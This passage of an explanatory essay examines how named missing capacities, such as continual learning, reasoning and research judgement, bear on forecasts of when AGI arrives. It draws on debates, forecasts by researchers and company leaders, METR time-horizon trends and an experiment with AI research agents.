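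Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness was mostly in perception. This is probably right, but a written description may also remove some of the reasoning, because its writer has already chosen which features of the picture to mention. On a cognitive definition, a system that can't see the pattern falls short of AGI, whatever the reason. The reason matters more for the timeline, since developers may know how to improve a model's vision but not its reasoning.

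Models sometimes fail a test because the test is flawed. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cited puzzles about stacking coloured blocks, on which the models of the time scored almost nothing once researchers had disguised the wording. According to a footnote in the essay, the disguised versions had objects that "feast" other objects, or replaced words with random strings of letters, and most people would have struggled to read them. The essay also cited a set of scheduling problems. A reader checked one and found that its official solution relied on a travel time the problem never gave and left out someone the solver had to meet.

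A system can also have a capacity but use it unreliably. The essay reports an argument by Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic that models may fail at long tasks only because small errors add up. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it completes a 15-step task 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵). At 99 percent per step, the figure is 86 percent. The weaker model may seem unable to plan even though it only needs to make fewer mistakes.

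### Gaps that close without special effort

Developers may close a gap while working on something else. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8 percent in May 2024, and GPT-5 scored 70.8 percent fifteen months later, against a human average of 88.9 percent. On MindCube, a test of remembering a space while moving through it, the same models scored 38.8 and 59.7 percent. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary progress to close such gaps. For physical intuition, they had no upward trend to extrapolate. The best models of 2025 did only slightly better than guessing on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott still say that large gains from ordinary engineering would not surprise them.

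The generality essay is a useful test of the argument because its reasoning was close to the four premises. It defined general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking that also works in new situations. It examined whether language models lacked this ability and, if so, whether larger models would acquire it or tools could compensate for its absence. According to the essay, AGI was at least one significant breakthrough away if models lacked the ability and neither scale nor tools would solve the problem. If models already had it, much shorter timelines became more plausible.

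Within months, OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on the block puzzles, including the disguised ones. A note at the top of the essay now says this result should significantly shift readers towards thinking that language models can reason generally. But OpenAI had trained o1-preview in a new way to write out its reasoning, rather than just making a larger model. So the sceptics may have been right that the existing method wasn't enough, though anyone who expected a better one to take a long time was mistaken.

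One commenter added that if language models lack something essential, forecasters should become less certain about when AGI will arrive rather than simply predict a later date. Whoever finds the missing ingredient might get powerful results from a fairly small system, so AGI could arrive sooner than in forecasts based on steady scaling.

### Benson-Tilsen against Demski

Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, argued about the last two premises in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). They agreed about much of the evidence. Demski had found that a language model could explain textbook category theory with no errors he could detect, but made basic mistakes when he asked it to use the ideas in a slightly new way. He accepted that models did badly on new tasks and learned inefficiently, and that AGI would take longer if this continued. He still put the chance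 of AGI within five years at 60 percent, and Benson-Tilsen couldn't see how he had reached that estimate.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that a general mind probably depends on several ideas about how to learn and think, most of which nobody has had yet. Evolution found such ideas by testing whole animals over whole lives, so a mutation that improves thinking only after 20 years of experience can still spread. But developers mostly learn from short tasks and small training runs, so they would rarely notice such an improvement. He therefore expects progress on whatever is quick to test, and sees no strong evidence that the other ideas are in place. On this view, someone who doesn't know how many ideas are missing should spread their forecast over many decades.

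He thinks the most important ability is originariness, his term for arriving at an idea oneself instead of copying it. The idea doesn't have to be new, so independently reinventing the wheel counts. On his account, a small child works out what chairs are largely by herself and later learns the word, while a language model gets both the concept and the word from people's writing. That writing leaves out most of the false starts and half-formed ideas behind a discovery, so a model can't learn from it how people make discoveries.

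Demski's first argument was that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that models learn from human writing, which could easily stop them there, and Demski agreed that this defeated the argument as he had stated it. His better argument was that developers had already changed their methods twice, and that each change had raised the limit:

- A model that only imitates text can do, at best, what people have written a lot about.
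- Chat training, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2022, rewards answers that people prefer. The limit becomes people's ability to recognise a good answer, which is usually greater than their ability to write one.
- Reasoning models, from 2024, learn from problems with checkable answers. The limit becomes whatever a computer can check, which can be far beyond what people can do.

He saw no reason to think that developers had run out of such changes, and he thought models were already slightly creative. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and it could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model was only attaching a name to concepts it already had. That describes the experiment fairly, since a model that knows Python doesn't need to invent the idea of a function. But Benson-Tilsen offered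 no test for when a concept counts as new, and Demski complained that a critic can always say the essential part is whatever models can't yet do.

Demski's two changes came 22 months apart. If changes of this size arrive at random, once every two years on average, and one in four supplies the capacity a forecaster has in mind, the mean wait for that capacity is eight years, with a 54 percent chance that it is still missing after five. If every change supplied it, that chance would be only 8 percent. Two events are a very thin basis for a rate, but the calculation shows how much the wait depends on the share of changes that supply the capacity. The two men disagree about that share, since Benson-Tilsen could accept that changes will keep coming at this pace and deny that any will be of the right kind.

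### The game of whack-a-mole

At a live debate between the two men, an audience member called Mateusz raised a different objection. He argued that if Benson-Tilsen kept naming weaknesses and Demski kept suggesting a remedy for each, Demski should eventually expect further weaknesses that nobody had named yet. Mateusz compared this to whack-a-mole and concluded that Demski needed a general understanding of intelligence before he could expect AGI soon.

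Mateusz could be right even if each weakness looks manageable on its own. If five capacities each have an independent 41 percent chance of causing a long delay, the chance that at least one will is 93 percent. Independence is a strong assumption, though, since one new method might supply several of the five.

Demski gave two replies. The first was that Mateusz had borrowed his comparison from AI safety, where missing one mole could be fatal. Developers trying to make AI more capable can keep trying after a miss, so they don't need a general theory. This reply answers the demand for a theory, but it leaves open how many moles there are and how long each one takes.

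The second reply was that AI systems might take over AI research. They would need only the abilities that speed up this research, not every human ability, and faster research could then address their other weaknesses. Even partial automation would free human researchers to think about new methods.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that automation could speed up the relevant research somewhat, but thought it unlikely to more than double the pace. He said most people never have the kind of idea needed, and more spare time doesn't produce proportionally more of them. He also believed the leading companies were working on something else, so tripling their speed wouldn't help. Demski pointed out that fields differ. A programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm ten times faster by finding several small improvements, and AI researchers can try an idea and see if it works. He thought AI's history suggests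 progress of this kind, and that Benson-Tilsen had not explained why the remaining progress toward AGI should be different.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen criticises two arguments for short timelines. One is the "no blockers" argument that AGI could come at any time because developers have removed certain obstacles that once stood in the way. He replies that a bridge doesn't stay up just because nothing stops it from doing so, and that an engineer has to know how to build one.

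Daniel Kokotajlo objects that some things succeed unless something blocks them, as when farmers bred better cattle for centuries without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen answers that the farmers were choosing among animals that evolution had already refined, whereas AI developers have no comparable stock of minds to breed from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if developers were adjusting detailed computer copies of human brains.

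The other argument is that AGI needs only one more thing, X. His examples of X include memory, continual learning, AI systems that do AI research, and networks that modify their own weights. He warns that the first working version of X is seldom the powerful version people had in mind. Self-play is one example. DeepMind's AlphaZero improved at chess by playing against itself, but children at play also invent the games, change the rules and pretend to be other people. A developer who copies AlphaZero's method doesn't yet have everything that play does for a child.

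The warning applies to gaps that developers have recently closed. GPT-6 Astra's retained reasoning and summaries are a kind of memory, and they made an enormous difference on ARC-AGI-3, but they don't let Astra accumulate skill over a career. Khoja and Hiscott's own forecast takes the form "we just need X", where X is mainly continual learning. Their argument is sound under their definition of AGI, which a system would meet by closing every gap on the list. A forecaster who defines AGI by its impact has more reason to worry, because the list may leave out something that research depends on.

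### Automating AI research before AGI

Demski's second reply suggests that a missing capacity might not delay AGI for long. Even if AGI requires a capacity that current systems lack and present methods won't supply, finding a new method might be quick if systems without that capacity can do much of the searching.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under one percent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), the figure uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it would also notice the problem, decide what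 to do, and test and deploy the solution without human help. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none had reached AL5, as The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* also reports.

Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and says its own models did the rating, so an outsider can't check whether a human expert would have put the same tasks at AL4. The figure also measures who does the work, not how much faster the research goes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), human review became the new constraint once Claude was writing more of the code, as Amdahl's law would predict.

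Claude's supervisors still choose the problems and judge the results, and new methods may depend most on those two tasks. AI has become very good at repeating what researchers have already done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. But the original researchers had already decided what was worth finding out, so the test doesn't measure how well a model chooses problems.

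### What happened when agents chose the experiments

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI could also make those decisions. They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data meets data unlike the data it learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to produce a paper on each. They could not look up the answers, and people who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

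The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with, so a lack of ideas was not the main problem. The agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside its model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would.

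The agents also had plenty of warning. Each could send its draft to a second AI agent that acted as a referee. In about fifteen rounds, this referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human graders. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. They responded to the criticism by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments. They finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and both papers were over the page limit.

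Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software and saw nearly all the same failures. But the sample is only two papers. The graders had their own approaches to the questions and knew that AI had written the submissions, which may have made them harsher, although the faults they described were serious. Newer models, including Astra, may do better. Kirgis and colleagues also say that nobody knows how much progress at leading companies depends on this kind of open-ended research rather than on steadily improving a measurable score.

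### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting systems can speed it up further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong this loop is. They ask whether progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same, and their condition is

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

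They put the return to research at about 1, so once algorithms become twice as efficient, it takes twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same rate. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double the research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

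Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 percent. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by about half, so the loop isn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself. The estimate relies on researchers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are easy to get wrong, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the true figure has been rising. The loop can also affect a timeline without passing the threshold, because AI that raises research effort by half can bring AGI closer while companies continue to add people and chips.

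Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee AGI either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI could rapidly get better at improving algorithms without acquiring the broad capabilities. Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates nearly all the computation in that process, the total falls by no more than half, and progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process.

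### The capacities that research needs

Kirgis and colleagues' agents already had the knowledge, coding skill and execution speed that research requires. Most of their failures look like weaknesses in what Burnell and colleagues call metacognition and executive functions, such as judging whether a result is good enough, abandoning a bad plan and keeping track of time. But Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was poor judgement, a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on one view. Even with complete records of what the agents did, it is hard to tell which capacity was missing.

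Present methods might produce better judgement. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers can use them to train agents, much as they trained reasoning models on checkable problems. The experiment couldn't show whether AI reviewers can tell the difference, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Analogical search and continual learning may matter more in longer projects. An agent that never thinks of a method from another field may not notice what it has missed, and six days is too short to show how much a researcher learns from years of failed experiments. Benson-Tilsen would add that the ideas AGI needs come from that kind of long struggle.

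How much automated research can help also depends on which capacity is missing. Execution speed is easy to measure, so agents can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. Continual learning is harder to measure, but a developer could test how well a system does a job after a month of practice, and agents could work to raise the score. Each trial might take a month, though, unless a shorter test predicted the result well. It may take years to learn whether an analogy between distant fields is useful, so agents would have much less feedback for improving analogical search.

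## Forecasts built on capacities and how they have fared

Many people name both a missing capacity and a date for AGI, but few explain how they get from one to the other. Khoja and Hiscott explained more than most in October 2025, so their forecast is worth examining closely.

### From a list of gaps to a date

Their method has three steps:

1. List the abilities on which the models lose many points in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues. For GPT-4 and GPT-5 there were seven.
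2. Decide whether each gap needs ordinary engineering, a standard breakthrough or a paradigm shift. They put six of the seven in the first class and continual learning, which the framework calls long-term memory storage, in the second.
3. Estimate when a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95 out of 100. Khoja gave this a 50 percent chance by the end of 2028 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030.

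Every step requires judgement, starting with the first, where Hendrycks and colleagues had to choose the abilities and their weights before anyone could list the gaps. The evidence for the second step is good for some gaps and thin for others. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts, but Anthropic's models did this much less often, so OpenAI could presumably improve too. The startup Sesame AI had better voice models than the leading companies, which suggests that those companies had put little effort into sound. For continual learning, Khoja and Hiscott relied mainly on the attention the problem was getting and on Amodei's remark that ideas close to existing ones might solve it, but neither shows how long a solution will take.

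The three classes don't come with durations, so Khoja's dates don't follow from the first two steps. They do imply something about continual learning, though. A model with full marks for everything except memory storage would score 90, so it can't pass 95 without earning more than half of the points for storage. A 50 percent chance of passing 95 by the end of 2028 therefore requires at least a 50 percent chance that developers will have made storage work fairly well by then. If the other six gaps each have a 95 percent chance of closing in time, independently of everything else, the figure for storage has to be higher:

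0.50 / 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.68

This is a slight overstatement, since the model can lose a few points elsewhere. Someone who accepts Khoja's whole list but thinks 68 percent is too high for an unsolved research problem should expect a later date than he does.

The date also depends heavily on how many breakthroughs are needed. Suppose that storage is the only real obstacle, and that breakthroughs of the right kind arrive at random at a steady rate. If there is a 50 percent chance of one in the 3.2 years from the article to the end of 2028, the average wait for a breakthrough is 4.6 years. If AGI needs two such breakthroughs, one after the other, the median moves from the end of 2028 to the middle of 2033.

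### The same gaps with different dates

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. In a January 2026 interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he named continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows and better long-term planning as the likely areas. These overlap with Khoja's list, but Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years.

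Part of the difference comes from how Hassabis defines AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying that AGI must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart. He also wanted it to match people's physical skill. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost every educated adult would fail this test, so a system could meet Khoja's standard years before it met Hassabis's.

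His definition doesn't explain why his dates have moved so much. The figures below come from *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*; Marcus; Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*; The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*; and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

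| When Hassabis spoke | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

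His latest range is almost the same as his first. In between, he moved the date back by several years and then forward again, while the gaps he named hardly changed. Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to progress with agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It also reports that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his dates may not all be pure forecasts.

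Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, shares the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave in January and accepts his reasons for thinking that current systems fall short of it. But Marcus concludes that AGI won't arrive this decade, so the two disagree about whether 2029 is a reasonable date.

Dwarkesh Patel gives continual learning as much weight as Khoja does, but they disagree about the last of the four premises, that a method will take a long time to find. According to Transformer, Patel argued in June 2025 that developers would not solve continual learning within the next few years. For Khoja's forecast to hold, there must be a better-than-even chance that they solve it by the end of 2028.

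Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He also said that month that AI agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), but by January he had changed his mind. He wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November, and agents wrote about 80 percent of it in December. He still complained that models build on wrong assumptions without checking them and don't ask for clarification when confused. In October 2026, Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quoted him on the "vertigo of the curve going vertical" among a small group of professionals, but reported no new date for AGI.

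Benson-Tilsen's forecast is much later than any of these. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gives AGI a 3 to 10 percent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40 to 45 percent chance in the 45 or so years after that. His median is around 2075, though he says these numbers are close to guesses. His definition requires AGI to have very large effects on the world. The missing ability he names is picking up new analogies and forming new concepts quickly. In a later note, he said he still believed basically all of this.

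When a commenter asked what would change his mind, Benson-Tilsen said an AI could come up by itself with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on its own, or match the language models of the time with 300 times less training data. He added that copying an existing model's abilities into a smaller one wouldn't meet the last condition. These tests are useful because they target the capacity he says is missing, though the first two need expert judges who agree on what is interesting or insightful.

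### Adding several gaps together

If AGI requires several missing capacities, it has to wait for the last of them. Suppose that three gaps must close, and that each has an 80 percent chance of closing by 2030. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them close by then is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

If the three gaps always close together, because one discovery fixes them all, the chance that all three close is 80 percent. It could be as low as 40 percent if each gap had a 20 percent chance of staying open but no two ever stayed open together, perhaps because researchers who gave up on one gap moved to the others.

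The answer is probably between 51 and 80 percent, since anything that speeds up AI research in general should help with all three. For example, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that AI systems greatly speed up this research. If they do, each gap has a 95 percent chance of closing by 2030, and if they don't, it has a 57.5 percent chance. Each gap still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance that all three close is

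0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.575³ ≈ 0.59

To forecast AGI, a forecaster who has given a figure for each gap must therefore also say how closely the gaps are linked.

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* proposes asking people to forecast capacities separately, alongside AGI or instead of it. The list would include continual learning, world models (a general grasp of how the world works), reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking actions into smaller ones) and creative idea generation. The essay suggests forecasters first look up how long researchers have worked on each problem. Papers on a form of hierarchical planning, for instance, go back to the early 1990s. The essay's guess is that many or most people would then give later dates for AGI.

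That guess is plausible. Someone who gives each of the five capacities an even chance by 2032, and treats them as independent, must give all five together only a 3 percent chance. Many people who think AGI could well arrive by 2032 have probably never noticed that their views about the separate capacities imply such a low chance.

But splitting a forecast into many steps can also make the predicted date too late. People tend to judge each step from where things stand today, when they should assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. If developers have already solved continual learning, planning, reasoning and world models by 2032, AI research has evidently gone very well, and the chance that they have also solved idea generation is much higher than 50 percent. People are also reluctant to call any step nearly certain, and ten steps at 90 percent each give only a 35 percent chance that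 all of them succeed. A list of necessary steps also leaves out ways around them, such as a good enough substitute for memory.

A forecaster can check for this bias by estimating the chance of AGI directly and also capacity by capacity. The second method multiplies the chance of the first capacity by the chance of each later one, given that the earlier ones have arrived. If the product is 10 percent and the direct estimate is 50 percent, at least one of the numbers has to change.

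### Extending a trend instead

Other forecasters avoid lists of capacities altogether. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to a model, and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

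Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person four hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) a horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) a horizon of 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent figures by up to 20 percent. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months.

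If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working year of about 2,000 hours in mid-2028. If it doubles every 89 days, it will get there in late 2027. However, the trend doesn't show whether a system with a horizon that long would be AGI, or whether the horizon will keep doubling until then.

Evidence about capacities can help with both questions. Most of a two-day task can fit into a context window and some notes, but a year's work depends on skills a person picks up along the way. If models still can't retain such skills, that is a reason to expect the trend to slow somewhere between a few days and a year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) suggests that AI does best when it can make small improvements and check each one, and has more trouble when a task needs a clever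 idea, as some algorithms do. If horizons grew quickly on the first kind of task and slowly on the second, an average of the two would hide the slowdown on the second.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, builds its dates around milestones in AI research. One is the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November the group was giving a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

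Tadepalli (2026) explains in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this newer forecast uses METR's findings about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He had largely endorsed those findings, but he doubts the forecast's conclusion. The forecast assumes that once AI is superhuman at AI research, reaching the top human level at nearly everything else is one more research milestone. People with longer timelines reply that this step needs inputs such as data from other fields, which AI researchers can't produce just by working faster. METR studied AI research at one company, so its findings provide no evidence on this point. Better evidence would come from tests of whether systems that improve quickly at AI research also improve at work where success is hard to check.

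The Forecasting Research Institute takes a third approach, surveying a panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) expected it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent by the 50 percent chance that a median implies gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so their median date is later than 2050 once the chance of no AGI this century is included.

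The institute itself thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It could find out how much capacities matter to the panel's forecasts by adding one question, which would ask when panelists would expect AGI if developers had solved continual learning by 2028. If the answers stayed near 2050, the panel must expect something other than continual learning to delay AGI.

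### Harth's case for a long wait

In February 2025, a writer named Harth argued that AGI was unlikely within ten years because language models were bad at sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. He thought the brain has one mechanism that generates thoughts and another that assesses them, and that language models have only the first. They can compensate by writing down a chain of steps, but one bad step ruins the chain unless the model notices it. Using numbers he admitted he had made up, he estimated that the best models could manage about four steps in a row. He thought AGI would have to work out more than a smart person could in ten years, so his best guess was that it was perhaps 15 years away.

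About two years earlier, Harth had written ten logic puzzles as a test and kept them private. He expected language models to stay bad at them indefinitely. By the end of 2024, models had solved only one. Then a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved two, and OpenAI's o3-mini solved three. Harth was more impressed by how DeepSeek's model reasoned than by its score, and said that his original hypothesis had mostly failed. He still expected a long wait for AGI, because reasoning is harder when nobody can easily check the steps or when it requires new concepts. He said that if models solved all ten puzzles within a year, he would think it more likely than not that language models could scale to AGI, and that he would probably think the same if they took three years.

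One commenter replied that models' horizons on mathematics and software were doubling every four to six months. At the faster rate, a horizon of half an hour would grow to 64 hours after seven doublings, or 2.3 years. The commenter expected AGI to take longer in practice, about seven years. Harth didn't find doubling at any fixed interval plausible. He expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every few months, because difficulty seemed to grow exponentially with the length of an argument.

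On software tasks, Harth's expectation has done badly so far. METR's figures rose from 60 minutes in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in March 2026. That is at least four doublings in 13 months, faster than even the commenter had suggested. But METR's tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, so the figures are weak evidence about the harder kinds of reasoning. Harth's revised view fits better with the results from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents did all the engineering for two research papers but judged their own results badly.

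Another reader accepted that the mechanism might be missing but asked why it should take a decade to build, when companies could put their best people and billions of dollars into it. Harth answered that nobody knows what date to count from. AI research began in 1956 and took 61 years to produce the transformer, but he didn't claim that the next idea would take another 61. The same difficulty affects the advice to look up how long researchers have worked on a problem. Thirty years of work by a few academics may amount to less than two years at today's AI companies.

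### Other predictions that have come due

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close the gap on ARC-AGI puzzles. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, so they were right that the gap was tractable, though practice on similar puzzles may have helped the model. ARC Prize expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people in new games, but this proved wrong within six months of ARC-AGI-3's release.

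Sholto Douglas's prediction that somebody would solve continual learning in 2026 is harder to score, because he gave no test. By Patel's standard, steady improvement at a job over months, it had still not come true by November. Douglas also predicted that robotics would start working much faster than people expect, and he gave no test for that either.

Optimists who did make testable forecasts have sometimes been wrong. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by September. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* points out that this wasn't true even at Anthropic. By May 2026 the company said that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code it merged, so Amodei was right that AI would take over much of the coding but expected it too soon. A sceptic who had concluded in September 2025 that AI couldn't take over most coding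 would have been further off.

In early 2025, Thane Ruthenis made a bearish forecast that put AGI 5 to 15 years away. He thought that training on checkable problems would make language models reliable tools for fixed tasks, but wouldn't give them a general ability to stay on course through long projects. METR's measured time horizons have grown quickly since then, but Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks were much tidier than real work. This objection makes his forecast hard to refute with METR's data, though it was reasonable to raise beforehand.

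Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions from mid-January about what AI would do that year. By early March, the forecast for time horizons on software tasks already looked too conservative. The prediction that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 seemed to have failed during a run of new AI proofs. On closer inspection the case was less clear, because proving a theorem is different from getting a paper into a top journal, and predictions about the two are easy to confuse.

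### Why the record is selective

These cases are not a fair sample of predictions about missing capacities. They come mostly from people who publish their views online and attach dates to them, and a striking failure attracts more attention than a forecast that slowly turns out to be right. Predictions also depend on when people make them. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, describes how timelines shortened after the first reasoning models in early 2025, then lengthened later that year to beyond where they had been before those models appeared.

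Scoring the forecasts this early also favours the optimists. A claim that AI won't do something for ten years can be proved wrong at any time, but it can't be proved right until the ten years are over. Suppose 100 people made such claims in 2025 and 60 of them will turn out to be right. If ten have been proved wrong by late 2026, the record shows ten failures and no successes. Claims that AI will do something by 2035 can be proved right at any time but can't be proved wrong before the deadline.

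A better record would include every prediction that a chosen group made on a certain date, even the dull ones, and would fix the tests before anyone knew the results. Khoja's forecast would suit such a record because it has a definition, a threshold and two dates, though someone would have to keep scoring new models. If no model passes 95 by the end of 2028, that will be only weak evidence against the forecast, since Khoja gave it a 50 percent chance of happening by then. If none has passed by the end of 2030, the evidence would be stronger.
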